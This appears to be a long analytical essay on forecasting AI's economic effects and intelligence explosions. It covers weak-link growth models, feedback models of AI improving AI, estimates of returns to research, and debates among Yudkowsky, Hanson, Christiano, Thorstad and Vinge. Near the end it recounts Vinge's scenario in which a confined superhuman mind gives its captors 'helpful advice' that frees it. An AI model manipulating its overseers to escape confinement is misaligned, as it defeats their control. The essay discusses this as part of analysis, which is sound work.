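The one-third figure assumes that cognitive work earns half of all labor income. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. Published estimates of how easily capital can replace labor mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the figure for individual tasks should be lower still. They also note that the share of business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

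This is good evidence that σ has been below one, but the estimates come from ordinary changes in prices, and the table applies them to an infinite change. The 2 percent for software also covers only the software industry's current work. Cheap software could take over work that currently counts as accounting or design, which would make the relevant share larger.

Charles Jones has also pointed out that weak links may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks. One reason, judging by the formula, may be that an economy has to improve nearly all its essential tasks to benefit fully from AI, while an attacker needs to disable only one to do serious harm. With σ at one half, perfecting a task that makes up 2 percent of the economy adds 2 percent to output. If an attack cut that task to a tenth of its normal level, 1/Y would rise to 0.98 + 0.02/0.1, or 1.18, and output would fall by 15 percent.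 Cutting it to a hundredth would reduce output by two-thirds.

### How much past automation contributed to growth

Jones and Tonetti studied how quickly machines have been removing weak links in the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, and in five industries over shorter periods. In their model, either people or machines can do any task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Switching to machines doesn't raise productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. After that, productivity at the task grows as fast as the machines improve. For example, a farm gains little in the year a harvester first costs the same as hand labor, but it benefits from each later improvement in harvesters.

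Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year in the private business sector. The accounting implies that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. The machines would have done the same set of tasks more and more cheaply, but the other tasks would have held back output.

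These results depend on an estimate of how many tasks machines were doing at each date, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far each was automated in each decade. It put the automated share at about one-third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic", and their robustness checks show that the results are sensitive to it. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The true lead could still be larger, but the data would no longer be enough to establish that.

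They also assume that firms automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first, at least on average. They defend this by observing that machines tend to be good at things people find hard, such as calculation, and bad at walking and seeing.

### Simulated growth to 2040 and beyond

For their forecast, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. This creates a feedback loop like the one Davidson described, in which new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks in research as well as production. They ran one version in which machines everywhere improve at the rate seen in the private business sector, and another that uses the rate seen in the computer industry.

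| | AI continues past automation | The whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly lead of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2030 | little above 2% | just over 6% |
| Growth in 2040 | below 2.5% | nearly 10% |
| Later | 2.5% by 2075 | infinite income by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the slower version, people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the faster one, average income is about 2.4 times that trend by 2040. The faster version starts with growth at more than twice the historical rate, so it is more useful as an extreme case than as a forecast from present conditions. Even so, the explosion takes about forty years, because the economy must first automate the last essential tasks.

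Each version also has three possible outcomes. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the model sets at 0.5 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti suggest that work such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused person with dementia at night could remain human for decades. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. The third possibility is that the share of tasks that people must do shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. In the slower version, no one could distinguish the three paths from economic data for the next 75 years.

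The third case depends on a number Φ, which measures how strongly ideas, output and automation reinforce one another. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one and explodes if it is above one. As an approximation,

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

where h is the yearly improvement in people's own work, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth of output. With h at 0.5 percent, x at 1.7 percent, σ at 0.3 and g at 3 percent, Φ is about 0.98. With x at 4 percent, as in the computer industry, Φ is about 2.1.

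An automation rate of 1.75 percent would bring Φ to one. A difference of 0.05 percentage points in a quantity that a language model estimated therefore separates an economy that settles down from one that explodes. Raising σ alone to 0.4 would also push Φ above one. Even the slower version is not evidence that growth will stay modest forever. Its long-run growth rate is 19 percent a year, although the economy takes far longer than a century to reach it.

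The prediction of a slow start is more robust, because growth accelerates only gradually whether Φ is slightly above or slightly below one. It also fits the steady growth of the past two centuries better than a model in which growth rises smoothly with output. But all these figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper. Jones and Tonetti call that version preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

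### Whether AI could do the reorganizing itself

Critics argue that advanced AI, unlike electric motors, could redesign a factory by planning the new layout, writing the software and training the staff. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a capable system could hire people and other AI systems for tasks it could not do alone. By this account, past technologies spread slowly mostly because people needed time to learn how to use them, and AI would provide that knowledge itself.

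Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the system and should stay there. Regulators and courts can reject an AI's plan, however good it is. They also find that AI seldom speeds up the parts of a job that hold it back, because earlier software has already made most of the easy savings. They argue that in law and scientific research, faster work often leads competitors to produce more. If each side in a lawsuit can write ten times as many motions, neither is better off and the court has more work to do.

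The history of electrification partly supports both sides. Some of the delay came from the time engineers needed to work out better designs, which AI could shorten. Much of the rest came from waiting for old buildings to wear out. Software companies have no such buildings to replace, and a new firm can organize itself around AI from the start, much as expanding industries built the first fully electric factories. There is less reason to expect AI to shorten the wait where a change needs new power lines or a new law. The normal-technology view is therefore weakest for purely digital work and strongest for regulated or physical work.

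*AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and reveals little about the technology they are adopting, so a change could take fifty years and still be unlike any earlier one.

### Whether a technology that acts and invents belongs in the same class

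Earlier machines replaced physical labor and left the thinking to people. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan himself describes a future in which chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI, and questions whether such a technology could be called normal. Electrification is a much weaker precedent for this future because factory owners in 1900 could not delegate their decisions to electric motors.

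Some earlier inventions helped people invent. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne et al., 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth until most people had one, and then the effect on growth faded. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, because the dynamo led to many further innovations and the microscope made research itself more productive. AI could resemble any of the three, so the reference class can include tools for discovery. But critics expect AI to choose what to study, whereas people make that choice when they use a microscope.

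Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will direct these tools, and that AI alone should be compared with people using AI. Chess is a difficult case for this argument. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games between teams of humans and computers, and for years he said that such teams beat the best computers. By about 2013, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think it happened because speed matters in chess, and they expect few real-world tasks to be similar. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that predicting the shapes of proteins did not depend on speed either. Human methods had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

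Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is more convincing about authority than about skill. A person who adds nothing to a decision can still have the legal right to make it, but whether that amounts to control depends on the person's ability to recognize a bad recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little, and that a reader could accept one without the other.

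### Whether the past can date future automation

The weak-link simulations have a similar difficulty. Jones and Tonetti use a curve to set how hard each remaining task is to automate, and they chose it to match American data from 1950 to 2023. Most of the automation in those years came from special-purpose machines and hand-written software, which took over one task at a time. A general system could take over many tasks at once, including some that the curve places decades apart.

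They allow for part of this. In their model, new ideas speed up the automation of later tasks, and the computer-industry version starts from a much faster pace of automation. They regard the two versions as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture. But human researchers did most of the inventing in the computer industry too. If AI did most of it, progress could begin faster than in either version, and the model has no data for estimating that speed.

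## The view that no precedent fits and the mechanism must be modelled

People did the inventing in every acceleration and every new technology discussed so far. Some forecasters think this makes the past a poor guide to machines that can invent. They take an inside view and try to estimate how much each improvement in AI would speed up the next one.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has five steps:

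1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
5. Machine intelligence would therefore "explode" and leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, the second is hard to deny, and the third follows from them. The fourth is only implicit in Good's text, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. But even if we grant the fourth step, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, which designs one that is 5 percent better, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first.

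Good's argument therefore needs a premise about how large the improvements are. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this premise the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in a designer's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Most of the later debate is about whether something like this holds, and for how long.

### Why the record of economic growth might not apply

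Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects economic precedents because the human brain hardly changed during any of them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he notes that people could not reinvest the gains from farming, science and computers in larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could buy more hardware and rewrite its own algorithms, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

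This may overstate the contrast, since writing, schooling and computers also made people better at inventing. But it is a good reason not to assume that a growth rate measured while humans did the research will hold without them.

Yudkowsky illustrates the value of knowing the mechanism with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Enrico Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Most of the neutrons came out at once, but the reaction needed the 0.6 percent that came later to keep going. If k had been about 0.6 percent higher, the reaction would not have needed the late neutrons, and the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could not have learned this just by extrapolating the graph of neutron levels. He knew it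 because he understood the mechanism, and he shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium. Researchers might still be able to use a model of AI improving AI to answer a rough question: whether the process's equivalent of k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is above or below one.

### What human evolution can show

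Yudkowsky does use the emergence of human intelligence from earlier apes as a precedent. The human cortex has roughly four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, but people can do far more than four or six times as much as chimpanzees. Progress also did not obviously get harder, since evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

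Human evolution is evidence against the idea that each further gain in intelligence costs exponentially more effort. It is weak evidence about a feedback loop, because natural selection made all the improvements and did not get better at making them as brains grew. Modern humans also lived as foragers for most of their history, so much of their later power came from knowledge that built up over generations. It is also a single case, which we study because it produced us. Yudkowsky calls the comparison of time intervals "incredibly oversimplified".

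### A model of the feedback loop

Recent models replace intelligence, which is hard to measure, with the quality of AI software, A. Economists who study research often assume that

growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

where E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps; it is below one if researchers get in one another's way or repeat one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

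While people do the research, E depends on how many of them a company can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of computer chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles whenever A doubles. Putting A in place of E gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if r = λ/β is above one and fades if r is below one. The equation has the same form as the one Roodman fitted to world output, with λ − β in place of B, but here each exponent describes a cause that researchers could in principle measure separately.

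Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from three fields of AI research. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as training efficiency currently takes to double. The table compares their case with two others that start at the same speed.

| | λ = 0.8, β = 1 | λ = 1, β = 1 | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 |
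|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.8 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 15% longer | the same | 24% shorter |
| Tenth doubling | 16 months | 4.5 months | 12 days |
| Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 7.6 years | 3.8 years | 18 months |

When r is 0.8, software still improves a thousandfold, but at a slowing rate. When r is 1.39, progress becomes ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. The speed also depends on the difference between the exponents, which r alone does not determine. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which most growth models rule out. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, the ten doublings that produce the thousandfold improvement take 22 months.

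In the fastest case, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. If that cycle has a minimum length, only a limited number of cycles fit into any period, and A stays finite however much each cycle adds. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

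Growth can still be fast with a minimum cycle time. Suppose each three-month cycle adds the square of the current level. Starting from 2, the level rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806 after nine months.

### Estimates of r

If research effort and software quality have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4 in a 2025 paper for the research organization Forethought, and Davidson and Tom Houlden later gave a central figure of 1.2. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues had found a value below 1 for chess programs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, covered three fields.

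| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

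Most of the central values are above one, but four of the six ranges include values below it. The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, and a count of papers on language leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, an idea that owed much to computer vision.

Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that a few of the most important innovations may bring large gains only in very large training runs. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. But the article also argues that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which would make r higher.

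### Whether scarce computing power would stop the loop

AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as to run on. Suppose research effort combines experimental computing power and labor in the proportion

E = (computing power)^(2/3) × (labor)^(1/3)

If computing power is fixed, doubling the labor raises effort by only 26 percent, and the effective value of r falls to a third of the original. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would put all their central estimates of r below one, with the estimate for language models falling from 1.89 to 0.63. The calculation gives computing power a weight of two-thirds, based on their guess at the share of the research budget spent on it.

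The formula may be wrong. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One model implies that labor can readily replace computing power, and the other implies that it hardly can. Chan and colleagues read the evidence as suggesting that an explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, but nobody knows how far this method can be extended.

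A bottleneck that prevents an explosion may still allow a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a version of the economists' argument in which unlimited AI labor makes software progress at most about 30 times faster, assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ in the weak-link formula) of about 0.83. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weight, progress could at most double in speed. A forecaster who accepts the bottleneck therefore still has to estimate how much it limits the speed-up.

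Tadepalli addresses a different problem with the simple model, which assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant researcher. This implies that a large enough group of first-year students would do better work than the best scientist at OpenAI. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't yet do at all. In this model, an explosion requires AI both to get cheaper to run and to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The second condition looks easier to meet because its equivalent of r is 3.45, compared with 1.07 for the first.

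Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. That figure depends on how the ranges were chosen, and the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it is not the probability of an explosion. More usefully, the simulations show that the pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

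### One project or many firms

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, before anyone had made such estimates. Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Its AI would improve its own software, use the improved version to find further improvements, and perhaps gain enough ability to build new technology before competitors could respond.

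Hanson expected many firms to improve AI together. Firms specialize, buy tools from one another and copy one another's ideas, so one firm's discovery soon helps the others. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that claims its tools improve one another so well that it will soon outgrow the whole economy. Investors would be right to doubt this, because every company uses tools to make tools and none has grown that way. Hanson also thought that intelligence consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which no project could collect alone.

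Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about method as much as about AI. Hanson wanted to use concepts economists had tested on many past cases, and was wary of new ones invented for a case nobody had seen. Yudkowsky thought a pattern holds only as long as its causes do. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a graph of computing power followed the same trend before and after a $1,000 computer became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky thought it would be strange for progress to continue at the old pace if such computers were doing the research.

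Yudkowsky's question is a strong objection to extrapolating the trend, but neither it nor the feedback model supports his claim that one project would win. If r is above one for the industry as a whole, ten firms could accelerate together or one could leave the others behind. Which happens depends on how quickly ideas leak, how long a leader can keep its best system to itself, and whether others can get enough chips. Hanson's tested concepts are much more useful for answering these questions about firms than for estimating r.

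### Fast but continuous change

Paul Christiano accepts that AI could transform the world quickly, but expects the change to be continuous. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the world economy's highest recorded rate. People called this a "slow takeoff", although it is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's view.

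Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build one that is slightly worse. Because so much money is at stake, companies will already be using the slightly worse one by then, and it will have changed the world. A small project could leap ahead only if everyone else overlooked an extremely profitable opportunity.

He also disputes the lesson from human evolution. Evolution did not select for the ability to make technology, so apes may have been far worse at it than their brains allowed, and a small change in what evolution favored could have brought a sudden gain. AI developers, by contrast, look for useful abilities at every stage, which leaves fewer large gains to find by accident.

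When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that one can nearly always find a smooth graph after a surprise, but that it is hard to know beforehand which graph will stay smooth. Christiano proposed settling the matter with bets on near-term events, but they struggled to find any they clearly disagreed about, since both expected most trends to continue for the time being. One exception was how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win was more likely than Christiano did.

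The feedback model mostly fits Christiano's view. Even when r is 1.39, progress starts at the present pace and accelerates without a sudden jump, with each doubling taking about three-quarters as long as the one before. But the model starts when AI already does all the research. If a single essential task held AI systems back until they learned to do it, progress could speed up abruptly at that point.

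### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could continue long enough to matter. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) argues that the hypothesis's defenders have provided very little evidence for such an extraordinary claim. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Turing was somewhat better at design, and he designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this covers one moment at the start of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison can't show that proportional gains would continue through many generations of machines.

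Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteen-fold. Thorstad sees no reason why AI researchers would avoid this, because the difficulty comes from the problems, not from who works on them.

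That is true, but the model already includes it as β. Diminishing returns stop the loop only if they outweigh the growth in research effort, and the chip figures suggest that they need not. An eighteen-fold increase in effort is about four doublings. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled more than twenty times over the same period, so the equivalent of r is about five. Yudkowsky had argued similarly in 2013 that chips were improving faster than investment in them was growing. But each new generation of chips also needed expensive factories, so this figure does not apply directly to software.

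Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, which is the weak-link argument applied to self-improvement, is harder to answer. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Tadepalli replies that the share that can't be sped up can keep shrinking. If it falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the limit rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. This reply works for tasks that AI can learn, but not for waits that skill can't shorten, such as a minimum training time.

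Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. However, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In the chess rating system, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any level, so a player whose rating rises linearly has exponentially improving odds against a fixed opponent.

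He invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate. It measures the length of task, by how long a skilled human would take, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli reports that it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes a little under half of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

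Progress has physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below one. But software can improve a great deal on the same hardware. Yudkowsky points out that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while using a fifth of the computing power.

How much these objections matter depends on how much the loop has to increase intelligence. Thorstad argues against the prediction of machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, but allows that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A superintelligence only has to greatly exceed the best humans, so a loop whose gains dwindled after a few rounds might still produce one.

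## Whether anyone can predict a mind smarter than their own

Forecasters can use a model of AI improving AI to estimate when and how fast systems would improve, but not what the resulting systems would do. Some writers think nobody can predict that. If they are right, understanding the mechanism of improvement helps little more than knowing the historical record, because forecasters still have to guess what a mind will choose when it may see options no person has thought of.

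### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the best-known version of the claim that people cannot predict a mind smarter than their own at a symposium in 1993. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "singularity" for the creation of minds more intelligent than people, a point at which "our old models must be discarded". He wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He had faced this problem himself when the editor John Campbell rejected his story about a superhuman.

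Part of his argument is about speed. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines could try out possibilities faster still.

We could partly predict a mind that differed from ours only in speed, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". At a million times human speed, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. We could not keep up with it, but we could guess that it would produce the kind of thing people produce when they have a very long time. Vinge was more interested in minds that differ from ours in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight, and he thought people might be just as unable to arrive at the insights of a strongly superhuman mind.

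The comparison with dogs may be too pessimistic. People have general ideas of evidence, strategy and computation, which dogs seem to lack. These ideas let us reason in the abstract about minds very unlike our own, even when we can't follow their thoughts. A superintelligence might still use concepts that nobody could explain to us, so this difference weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it.

Vinge himself made several predictions about superhuman minds, including that nobody could safely confine one. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their own home by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Vinge was predicting that such a mind would escape, but not how it would do so.

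In a 1998 online debate, Vinge restated his position more cautiously. According to Hanson (1998) in *Singularity*, Vinge now held that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson accepted that wording and concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He thought the real dispute was about timing, since most people would agree that a billion more years of technology could produce a world we can't imagine, but Vinge expected something like that within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

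Taken literally, the claim also has an implausible consequence. If people could know nothing about the world after superintelligence, they would have no reason to build it one way rather than another.

### What Vinge's Principle rules out

A narrower claim, known as Vinge's Principle, is that you cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do in a domain. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, derives it from Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov:

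1. Suppose an amateur can name the move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. The amateur can then sit down at a board and play those moves.
3. The amateur therefore plays at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But the amateur can't play that well, so the supposition is false.

Deep Blue's programmers were in the same position as the amateur. Once their program played better than they did, they could no longer work out its moves in their heads.

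This rules out a perfect forecast, but not a good one. Suppose the amateur guesses each move correctly 90 percent of the time. The chance of getting forty moves in a row right is then about 1.5 percent, and the four or so moves the amateur gets wrong may be the ones that decide the game. Even without knowing its moves, the programmers knew that Deep Blue would obey the rules of chess and try to win.

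The principle does not apply to domains simple enough for people to play perfectly. Even a flawless tic-tac-toe program can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. Unpredictability is also not a sign of greater intelligence. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a program less competent than people may still surprise them because it searches among options they rarely consider.

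A reader of the Arbital entry objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue exactly by doing its calculations on paper. That is true, but Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle is therefore about what people can predict without a machine and early enough for the prediction to be useful.

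Developers can run a copy of an AI system to see what it does. This works well for chess, where the copy needs only the position on the board. To predict the system's behavior in the world, they would have to give the copy every input the original will receive, including people's reactions to its actions.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. That seems right for the exact actions of a smarter agent, but whether the results of those actions are also unpredictable is a separate question.

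### Predicting the result without the moves

Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a smarter agent's next action and more sure of the result it will bring about. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) illustrates it with a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't tell which way the friend will turn at any intersection, but you can be confident of reaching the airport. You would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took different streets.

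Forecasters usually start from the present and work forward. Astronomers, for example, predict a planet's position by calculating its motion step by step. A passenger in a car can skip the steps and predict where the car will end up from where the driver wants to go and how well the driver can get there.

The same reasoning gives a testable meaning to the belief that one player is better than another. Suppose Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player guessing either one's next move would choose whatever looks best to a weak player. Believing that Kasparov is better changes the weak player's forecast of who will win, but not the guesses about moves.

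### Deep Blue and a player that moves at random

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show that someone can have a probability for every move without having one for the result.

On each turn, an amateur playing chess against Deep Blue writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and the amateur has no idea which is best, assigning 5 percent to each is a perfectly calibrated forecast. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the amateur's probabilities. The amateur's forecast for any given position is therefore the same for both players, but the amateur should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

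A simplified game shows how much worse RandomBlue can play than Deep Blue. Suppose the game lasts 40 turns, each turn offers 20 moves of which only one is sound, a single unsound move loses, and Deep Blue always finds the sound move. If the amateur assigns each move a probability of 5 percent, RandomBlue's chance of playing a perfect game is 0.05^40, or about one in 10^52. Even if the amateur always assigns the sound move 80 percent, RandomBlue plays a perfect game only about once in 7,500 attempts. RandomBlue makes these mistakes because it chooses moves at random according to the amateur's probabilities, which have no effect on Deep Blue's play.

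A surprising move also means something different depending on which player makes it. Suppose Deep Blue makes a move that the amateur thought had only a 1 percent chance. Deep Blue could have made the move the amateur expected but rated this one higher, so the amateur has probably overlooked something and should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move in the same position, it has selected an unlikely move by chance. The move is probably as bad as it looks, so the amateur should expect to win sooner.

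These beliefs are consistent only because the amateur has limited computing power. A forecaster with unlimited computing power could search the entire game, work out which move Deep Blue would choose and give that move 100 percent. RandomBlue would then always draw that move and play exactly like Deep Blue. The amateur can't do this calculation, so the 5 percent expresses ignorance of which move is best, even though Deep Blue's choice may not be random at all. The amateur also knows that Deep Blue will have picked its move because it helps to win, and the list of probabilities leaves this out.

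A strange move by a beginner is usually a mistake, and a strange move by Deep Blue could be a software bug. An amateur playing Deep Blue can take such a move as a sign of trouble only because of Deep Blue's record. When a new AI system does something odd, its developers may have no such record to go on and will have to work out whether it was a blunder.

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it even when no intelligence is involved. For example, a ball in a pinball machine bounces unpredictably but ends up in the hole at the bottom. One answer is that someone who knows the odds of every bounce can prove that the ball will fall in, whereas someone who has odds for each of Kasparov's chess moves can't tell who will win without also knowing that he is trying to win.

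Another reader raised the thermostat, which is a better objection because a thermostat does act toward a result. If it is set to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. There is nothing mysterious about this kind of forecast, but it fails when the system is too weak to reach its target. If the windows are open in a blizzard and the heating can't keep up, the room will be cold whatever the setting.

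### How a rating gap forecasts a result

In chess, the forecast can be a number. Players have ratings based on their past results, and the weaker player's expected score in a game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the difference between the two ratings, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. With a gap of 800 points, 10^(800/400) is 100, so the weaker player expects 1/101, or about 1 percent.

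| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% |

The formula doesn't use any information about moves. We can be surer of the result as the gap between the players widens, even though the weaker player finds the stronger one's moves harder to guess.

This precision comes from the outside view, since ratings summarize many games played under the same rules. No superintelligence has such a record, and the contests people worry about don't have fixed rules.

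The table also shows that knowing two players' skill does not help predict the winner when they are evenly matched. If AI passes through the human range gradually, people and AI systems will be roughly equal at many kinds of contest for a time. Forecasts based on skill would be least useful then, and would improve only once the systems were far ahead.

### Whether the conditions hold outside the chessboard

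A forecast of this kind needs a known goal, a large gap in skill and a domain that contains all the options that matter. A chess game between a champion and a beginner meets all three conditions. It is much less clear that they would hold for a superintelligence acting in the open world.

The system's goal is the most disputed part of such predictions. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program. Developers of current AI systems instead use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network so that it scores better in training. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no one can foresee what such a system will want. They compare training with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but also gave them a taste for ice cream.

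Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labor, think the comparison between natural selection and AI training is wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they think it is more like the way a person learns. A child surrounded by people who believe that lending money at interest is immoral, for example, will very probably grow up to believe it too.

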